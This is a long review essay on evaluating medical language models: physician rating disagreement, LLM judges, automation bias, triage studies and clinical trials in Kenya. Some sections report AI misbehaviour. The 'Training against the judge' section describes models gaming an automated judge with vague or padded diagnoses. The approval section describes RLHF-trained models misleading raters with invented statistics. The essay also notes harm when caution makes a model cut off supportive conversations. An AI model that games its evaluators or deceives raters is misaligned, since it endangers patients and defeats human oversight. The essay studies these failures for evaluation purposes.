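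Matching the experts' proportions makes sense for a question about income inequality, one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, but it would be a strange way to advise patients. If a third of physicians think the man with the tight chest can wait, a model that tells a third of such men to wait makes their treatment depend on chance. *On the Algorithmic Bias* likewise supports matching preferences only on questions with no single correct answer. It would be better to train the model on a third answer, in which it asks the man about the fact that divides the physicians or tells him plainly that doctors differ and why.

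### Ways to combine the ratings

Suppose three physicians rate the safety of an answer at 4, 4 and 1 out of 5, and the developer counts a 4 as acceptable. The usual methods lead to different results:

| Method | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 3.0 | The answer looks the same as one that three physicians rated 3 |
| Majority vote | Acceptable, by two to one | The objection disappears |
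| Adjudication | Whatever the physicians agree on, or a senior colleague decides | Expert time, and pressure to conform |
| Safety veto | Rejected, or held for review | More false alarms as the panel grows |
| Modelling disagreement | Two in three accept it, with reasons recorded | More data, and somebody still has to decide |

Averaging ratings is a good way to reduce random error. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability from 0.087–0.295 to 0.223–0.556, which is still poor to fair. They object that an average may match no psychiatrist's actual judgement. This isn't always a fault, since people with different priorities often accept a compromise. But the compromise has to make sense in itself, and if one physician advises calling an ambulance and another advises waiting a week, neither would recommend something halfway between.

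With enough raters, a majority vote always returns a verdict that some physicians hold, but 94.1% of cases in HealthBench had exactly two raters, so most disputes were ties. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each conversation, and the clinicians split two to one on 25.1% of ratings. The doctoral-level psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of those 113 splits. If each clinician had been equally likely to dissent, the number would have been about 38. The psychologists may have been more accurate, or the other clinicians may have learned to rate as the psychologists did. Either way, a developer that reports only majority verdicts conceals how many of them were close.

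Adjudication suits disagreements that arise because a rater overlooked something. Vowels and colleagues used the most common rating for each item, and two members of the research team settled ties and discrepancies by going back to the transcript and the rubric. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, because one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy. They also warn that a long discussion may lead raters to conform. They didn't test either claim, and they concede that more practice might have reduced the differences. A developer can limit the risk of conformity by recording each physician's rating before the discussion, having her write down her reason, and publishing how many ratings changed.

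A safety veto, which keeps a rubric score from hiding a dangerous dose, can also apply across raters, so that one physician's objection stops an answer. If each physician wrongly objects to 5% of safe answers and their mistakes are independent, a panel of three will stop about 14% of safe answers and a panel of ten about 40%. A physician with strong views can stop even more. If a score of 2 on boundaries had triggered a veto, psychiatrist C alone would have stopped 92% of the answers. An objection should therefore count as a veto only if the physician names the passage and the injury it could cause. The developer also has to consider the harm that caution can do. Jafari and colleagues note that people with little access to professionals may suffer most when a model cuts off a supportive conversation to send them elsewhere.

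Modelling disagreement means keeping the separate ratings and training a system to predict their spread or what each kind of expert would say. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, so that developers can tell whose standard a label reflects. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general chatbot can't easily do this, because they don't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger. They would also need many experts of each outlook, because with only one of each, the system would only learn to imitate those individuals.

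The same researchers want disagreement to serve as a warning, so that a model behaves more cautiously or calls in a human when experts would be likely to differ. The model would have to recognise such cases in advance, which the HealthBench study suggests is hard. The study's best predictor of disagreement, which used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictors based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. For now, developers can use disagreement they have already measured to select answers for review, but they shouldn't rely on a model to detect it in a live conversation.

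No method of combining ratings can settle how much risk a patient should run. If the physicians agree on the facts about the man's chest but disagree about whether he should see a doctor that day, the developer should show their risk estimates to people who might have to live with the result, and publish the disagreement along with the choice. Anyone deciding whether to approve the model could then see that a third of the physicians would have sent him to a doctor that day.

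## Automated judges and the errors clinicians miss

Training requires ratings for far too many answers for physicians to discuss each one they disagree about. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training ran for 300 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions, for a total of 153,600 answers. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated evaluation in medicine, describes physicians who took about ten minutes to rate each AI-written summary of a patient's records. At that speed, one physician working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to rate all 153,600 answers, and training would have to pause after every batch until she finished rating it.

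Developers therefore use clinicians' ratings to build or check an automated substitute, such as a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. In the study of summaries, the LLM judge took 22 seconds per summary, and its scores agreed well with the physicians' (an ICC of 0.818).

### Validating a judge, step by step

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on real patients' questions. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had given surgical patients an AI assistant that answers questions about preparing for an operation and recovering from it. The validation went as follows:

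1. The team defined the labels. A question was either within the assistant's scope or outside it, and the assistant either handled it properly or did not, which gives four categories.
2. Two physicians put 132 invented questions to the assistant and labelled the results. The team compared the judge's labels with theirs, revised the judge's instructions and then froze them.
3. Two physicians from a pool of three independently labelled each of 1,285 exchanges with 112 real patients. They discussed any disagreement and brought in the third physician when necessary.
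4. The judge labelled the same exchanges, using the question, the answer, the type of surgery and approved clinical guidance.
5. The team compared the two sets of labels and counted the errors in each direction.

The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Reducing the four categories to correct and incorrect gives this result:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
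|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

If physicians had read only the answers that the judge marked as incorrect, they would have read 372 answers instead of 1,285 and found 322 of the 357 faulty ones. They would have missed the other 35, which made up about 4% of the answers that passed. The hospital could estimate how many such errors remain by having physicians read a random sample of the answers that passed.

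The study doesn't show how many dangerous answers the judge missed, because "incorrect" covered everything from an incomplete reply to a failure to send someone to emergency care. Collaco and colleagues examined why the judge rejected 50 answers that physicians accepted, and found that it rejected half of them for not being complete or specific enough. They did not do the same analysis for the 35 faulty answers it passed, although these matter more for safety. The judge and the assistant used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The judge had access to additional clinical guidance, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

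### When clinicians are a weak standard

Automated judges look less impressive when the task is harder to define. In *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a jury of three language models scored open-ended medical answers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.47 between the jury's scores and clinicians' scores, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The researchers conclude that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians.

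That conclusion depends on 56 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's agreement runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On 31 clinical notes, the jury agreed with the clinicians less (0.31) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.46). On 25 answers to medical questions, it agreed with them more (0.63 against 0.52). When clinicians agree this poorly, matching them as well as they match each other is a low standard. BERTScore, a formula that measures how similar an answer is to a reference text, reached 0.44 overall. By the same argument, it could replace clinicians too, even though it can't detect a dangerous dose unless the error makes the text less similar to the reference.

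A better test compares both the automated judge and an individual physician with the majority view of a larger panel. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) did this for the narrow task of deciding whether a clinical summary contained a particular fact. A jury of ten language models agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap, so the jury may not be better than one physician, but it was not clearly worse.

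A model may match experts closely on one criterion but not on another. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five language models and three experts rated the same 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' median label 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but 70% of the time on the extent of possible harm and 49% on empathy. Serious faults were rare, so on some criteria a model could agree with the experts often while hardly ever finding a fault. The researchers therefore wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and the models flagged almost all of them. This test is more informative than agreement with experts because the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

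High agreement can hide errors that both the judge and the physicians miss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the physicians notice 60 of those and pass the other 40. A judge that missed the same 40 would agree with the physicians on all 1,000 answers. A perfect judge would flag all 100, agree with the physicians on only 960 answers and appear worse. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, the human reviewer missed that an answer about asthma wrongly included drugs for other conditions, but an LLM judge flagged the error. A developer should therefore ask other physicians to re-examine disagreements before counting them as the judge's mistakes.

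Automated judges also have their own biases. Genovese and colleagues report that one judge based on GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even when people preferred the human-written ones.

### Training against the judge

A judge that passes validation can become less reliable once a model trains on its scores, because the model learns to write answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by comparing judges with three stronger models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria. The researchers then trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. With a judge that initially agreed with the stronger models on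 92% of criteria, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways medical models exploit an automated judge. They add rare diseases to their answer for every case, since one might be right, or they give diagnoses so vague that they fit many diseases. For the man with the tight chest, "a cardiovascular problem" could earn credit whether he had angina or an inflamed heart lining. To discourage vagueness, the researchers penalise the model if its diagnosis also matches most of the diseases considered and rejected in the original case report.

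A judge that agrees with clinicians on the untrained model's answers may therefore still score the trained model's answers poorly, so developers should check its agreement with clinicians again during and after training.

### How often physicians catch a wrong answer

Automated judges can inherit clinicians' oversights, and developers often rely on clinicians to catch what the judges miss. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) divides checking an answer into three steps. A physician has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the stated facts, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the evidence and suits the patient. Ashoo considers the first step straightforward and the second slow, and doubts that anyone has time for the third.

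In several experiments, researchers gave clinicians wrong advice to see whether they would notice. These experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

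Physicians offered sound ChatGPT suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the harm was confined to the three cases with flawed suggestions, scores on those cases would have been about 28 points lower. The groups differed even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

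The comparison group received good advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier trial of diagnostic AI suggests it is. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own, and that their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

Experience helps clinicians catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

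| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists interpreted images, and no language model was involved. In the closest experiment to rating text, primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients. They missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

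A paid rater might do better, because her job is to find faults and she has no patients waiting. But the better the model, the more good answers she will read between bad ones, like the radiologists who were shown ten correct suggestions first. Forming her own view of the case before rating an answer should protect her somewhat.

Physicians are much better at correcting records of events they know about. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers checked 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. They also found six omissions, but physicians writing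 by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so the omissions were probably not very important.

The difference probably lies in what the physician can compare the text with. A doctor who treated a patient's wrist knows whether she applied a splint, but she often has no such knowledge to check a diagnosis against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. Clinicians' success at correcting notes is therefore weak evidence that they can catch errors in medical advice.

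### Answers that win approval without being right

Training on approval can make errors harder to notice. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = c · a + (1 − c) · f

If half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones, overall approval is 60.5%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%, although the model is no more accurate. Training on approval rewards this change just as it rewards a real improvement.

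Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one task, a small model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of the model with RLHF. One version used a reward model built from people's ratings of such arguments, and the other used a reward model built from general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to decide, from the passage and the model's argument, which answer was correct. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

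| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After the first kind of training, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as authoritative-looking statistics, and contradicted itself less. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

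None of these raters were judging medical advice, and the models are small and old. Large developers also combine approval with other rewards, and physicians know more about chest pain than these participants knew about the passages. But the participants could consult the passage, while a physician judging an answer about a stranger has no record to check it against. Training on approval could also make a false explanation of why the man's tight chest must be muscular more persuasive. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on correctness, instead of on a stand-in for human approval, misled people far less often when they were wrong.

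### Rating a model that outscores the rater

Some models' answers already score higher than physicians' written answers on HealthBench Professional. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, an older model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Physicians who could consult the model did not score significantly higher than those who couldn't. Those with access may have asked it poor questions or rejected some of its good answers.

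Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no clinical questions correctly and a physician answers 75% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 30% of all questions, with the model right on 22.5% and the physician right on 7.5%. If she marks the model wrong whenever it contradicts her, three-quarters of her corrections will be mistaken, and a model trained on them may get worse. A majority vote of five such physicians would be about as accurate as the model, but only if their mistakes were independent of one another.

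She can still be a useful rater if she checks parts of the answer against evidence other than her own opinion. She can look up whether a cited trial enrolled patients like this one, compare a dose with the prescribing information, and notice that the model never asked whether the tightness came on with effort. Even if she would not have thought of a rare disease, she can order the test that confirms it, and she knows whether her hospital can do that test today. She is less useful when an answer depends on weighing many uncertain findings, because her disagreement with the model may only reflect the model's greater skill.

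A developer should therefore ask for a reason that someone else can check. Even from a physician who would have got the diagnosis wrong, the comment "The model ignored his blood pressure tablets" is much more useful than a score of 2 out of 5, because another person can confirm it.

### Planted errors, outcomes, AI critiques and time

When developers plant errors, they know what raters should find without relying on the raters' own judgment. If physicians catch one-third of the planted errors and report ten genuine ones, there are probably about 30 genuine errors in total, assuming both kinds are equally easy to spot. The genuine ones may well be harder. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of error in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance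 on models that had become misleading through RLHF. Developers should therefore include mistakes that earlier raters missed as well as invented ones. The trials of automation bias used planted errors to measure physicians' performance, but did not test whether routinely planting errors makes physicians more careful.

Checking advice against what happened to patients would reveal mistakes that every clinician shares. If the man waited a week and had a heart attack, the advice to wait looks much worse than it did to the raters. But outcomes take time, and serious ones are rare. If 2% of such patients have a heart problem, about 20 in 1,000 will, and a model that misses 10% of those cases will miss only two fewer than a model that misses 20%. The man may also ignore the advice, or recover in spite of it. And a model can still exploit a judge that compares its answer with a known diagnosis, as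 the models that gave vague diagnoses did.

Of these remedies, a warning from other AI systems has the best experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

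The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, so the three models had little reason to share them. If all three shared a mistake, a green light could make physicians less careful. Explanations from the faulty model seem to help much less. In the earlier trial of biased diagnostic AI, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations didn't significantly help.

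More time per case should help when raters can look something up. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers about the passages, so careful readers could find them. The raters, with three minutes each, often couldn't. However, the researchers did not vary the time limit, and the programming students made more mistakes judging the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them.

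Ashoo points out that if a doctor has to read the studies and reach her own conclusion in order to check a model, it's unclear why she should use the model at all. This is a serious objection to relying on doctors to catch errors during a busy clinic. It's a weaker objection to having them evaluate a model before release, when an hour spent on one answer may reveal a fault that would affect thousands of patients. Developers can't have doctors spend an hour on every answer, but they can for a random sample of those that the automated judge has passed.

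## Why good ratings do not establish readiness for use

Suppose physicians spend an hour on each of a few hundred answers that an automated judge has passed, and find nothing wrong. The developer then knows that the model can answer those questions well, but not whether it will be safe for a patient who asks about tightness in his chest. His question may not resemble the test questions, and he may leave out important symptoms, misunderstand the reply or fail to act on it. If his doctor uses the model, its advice may reach her after she has settled on a plan. Dangerous answers may also be too rare to turn up in a few hundred cases, and the next update may change the answers.

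### One answer, two uses

A rating describes an answer, but the same answer can be acceptable for one purpose and dangerous for another. Sariyar (2026), in *Clinical warrant in medical LLM evaluation*, therefore judges an output together with a particular use of it. Clinical warrant is the judgement that the output meets the requirements for that use, given its role, its user and the setting.

If the output proposes any care, including waiting, the evaluator first asks whether that care is clinically appropriate. Five further conditions apply to every output. Take the sentence "Strained muscles often cause chest discomfort", which is true and appears in answer A:

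| Condition | In a leaflet about chest pain | As the reason the man can wait a week |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness: is the proposed care right? | Not applicable, since the leaflet proposes no care | Failed: new tightness on effort needs prompt assessment |
| Role fit: does the output keep to its assigned job? | Met: it educates | Met, if the developer offers the model for advice on urgency |
| Case sufficiency: does the model know enough about the patient? | Met: a general statement needs no history | Failed: the model hasn't asked about other symptoms |
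| Evidence adequacy: does the evidence support this use? | Met | Failed: what is common in general doesn't show what he has |
| Preserved qualifications: does the text keep the exceptions? | Met, if the leaflet lists warning signs | Failed: it leaves out tightness on effort |
| Authority and accountability: does an authorised person decide and answer for it? | Met: his doctor decides | Unclear |

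Any condition that fails or remains unclear blocks the use. In one of Sariyar's examples, a system recommends pausing a patient's medicine, shows the evidence and asks the prescriber to approve. This use is warranted, but it would not be if the system paused the medicine before the prescriber approved. A physician who rated only the recommendation would give it the same score in both cases, because the advice is identical.

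Sariyar illustrates the scheme with 15 constructed examples but has not yet tested whether evaluators would apply it consistently. Physicians disagree about single rubric criteria often enough to give reason for doubt. Judging whether outputs are warranted also doesn't show whether a service does any good overall because, as Sariyar notes, a beneficial service can produce unwarranted outputs and an ineffective one can produce warranted outputs. Researchers have to observe people using the service to find out whether it helps.

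### From a tidy case to a patient's own words

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical tests for language models. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style questions but 45% to 69% on tests based on clinical practice. The size of that gap means little, because some of the practice tests, such as HealthBench, award rubric points instead of marking answers right or wrong. Newer models also score higher. But the review is right that passing an exam is weak evidence of readiness.

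Even a test based on practice usually starts from facts that somebody has already selected. A test case might describe "a 58-year-old man with hypertension and chest tightness on exertion, relieved by rest", while the man himself might type that his chest felt a bit funny yesterday. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own words and such a case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, so whoever wrote the test case has already done much of the physician's work. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

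Results also depend on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. Half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models were weaker at telling problems that needed a routine appointment from those that patients could watch at home, and such cases probably make up far more of what the public asks about.

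### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people have to get medical answers from a language model themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

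| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients (a language model) using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action no more often than the control group did. They were worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

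The conversations went wrong in two places. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. Some of this drop occurred because the models didn't get the necessary facts or misread them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 people added more symptoms later. The larger drop came when people had to choose among the models' suggestions. Models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions people listed at the end were only slightly better, at 39% correct.

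The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

The wide gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is in naming the condition, but for the man with the tight chest, going to the right place matters more. The models alone chose the right place only 56.3% of the time, so they had less correct advice to pass on. The participants were also acting out a scenario for £2.25, and a frightened person might read a reply more carefully than they did, or less carefully.

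Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether users would do better too. Developers can't answer that with simulated patients, because their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success in the same scenarios.

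### What the 52% in the ChatGPT Health test measures

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, to make 60 vignettes. They ran each vignette in 16 versions, which produced 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as lack of insurance. Three physicians on the research team had set the correct level of urgency.

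Only four of the 60 vignettes counted as clear emergencies, and they described two patients. One had a worsening asthma attack and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 of the 64 answers about these patients, and 28 of those 33 were about the asthma patient. All 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, found no under-triage in 128 answers.

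The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six leading models in four formats:

| Format | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy on all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter required | 17% | 81.8% |
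| Original wording, answer in prose | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, letter required | 21% | 84.4% |

Two language models converted the prose answers to letters. They put every answer they scored as under-triage in the category "within 24–48 hours", although many of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. The four-point scale has no level for same-day care. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

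In an earlier version of the reply, the researchers made the stronger claim that models did better when patients wrote naturally, and in the title they blamed format, "not model capability". When they ran the original vignettes, natural wording with prose answers did slightly worse than the original prompt. They withdrew the general claim and changed "not" in the title to "not only".

They also acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. This undercuts the claim in their discussion that the rate changed while the clinical content of the advice stayed the same. They did not test ChatGPT Health. And because they ran one version of each vignette instead of 16, the matching figure for ChatGPT Health is one under-triaged answer in four, and four answers are too few for a comparison.

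The original study shows that ChatGPT Health, when it had to pick a letter, repeatedly chose a delay of a day or two for an asthma attack that three physicians considered an emergency. It can't show what share of real users' emergencies the product misses. The reply shows that the measured rate can triple when the format changes, but not that the product is safe. Under-triage was most frequent when the model answered a patient's own words in prose, the format closest to ordinary use. A physician on the reply's team disagreed with the emergency label for asthma, so part of the dispute is about the standard used to judge the answers. The patient couldn't answer the model's questions in either study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting those answers in advance, which would be an easy improvement.

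One of the original findings concerns a crisis-line banner in ChatGPT Health. The banner appeared for all 16 versions of a message in which a 27-year-old wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but never when the same message included normal test results. A clinician who rated only the text of the replies would have missed this, because the banner is part of the product around the model.

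Under-triage persists in newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With 50 answers per model, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

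### From expert ratings to patients in Kenya

The fullest comparison of expert ratings with patients' outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, diagnose patients and prescribe treatment. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, comments on their notes.

The early ratings were encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which Penda's staff scored 99 of the tool's outputs and found none unsafe. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six Kenyan family physicians rated the answers that five models and local doctors, most of them recently qualified, gave to 507 written cases. Without knowing who had written each answer,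 they rated the models higher on nine of 11 qualities. On the scale for the extent of possible harm, where 5 was safest, the doctors averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68.

A larger review of real use, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was less reassuring. Physicians examined 1,469 uses of the tool's first version and judged that 99% of its advice matched local guidelines, but 115 outputs (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted 67 of these at least partly in their final notes, although follow-up found no patient who was harmed.

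If the audit had drawn on outputs with the same 7.8% rate, it would have had about one chance in 3,000 of finding no harmful advice. The auditors probably had a higher threshold for calling advice unsafe. If they counted only major concerns, which the later review found in 2.5% of cases, the chance of finding none would have been about 8%. Researchers who report "no unsafe answers" therefore need to state what the reviewers would have counted as unsafe.

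Penda also had problems that no rating of the text would have revealed. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. For the second version, the team considered delivering advice when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change, so the tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. Early on, it raised too many urgent alerts about missing history, and Penda relaxed the threshold so that clinicians wouldn't start ignoring them.

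Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the second version. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians judged care from the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the record more than it improves care.

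*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients benefited, in a randomised trial. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert raters again preferred the notes written with AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis being recorded were 1.74 times as high in those notes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

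After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference, perhaps because some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but can't exclude a modest one.

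Better-rated advice may have changed outcomes so little because clinicians often didn't follow it. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with urgent alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. Most patients would also have recovered anyway, since about 98% of the control group had no treatment failure.

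### Two more favourable studies

Google's system AMIE interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier simulations with actors as patients, it matched or outperformed primary care doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know whether a treatment plan came from AMIE or a doctor rated AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient and reading AMIE's transcript first.

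These results support using AMIE to prepare for a supervised visit. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and the study also left out pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The physician watching the chat corrected AMIE's mistakes with the patient afterward, so the lack of interruptions doesn't mean AMIE made no errors. AMIE's treatment plans never reached patients or their doctors.

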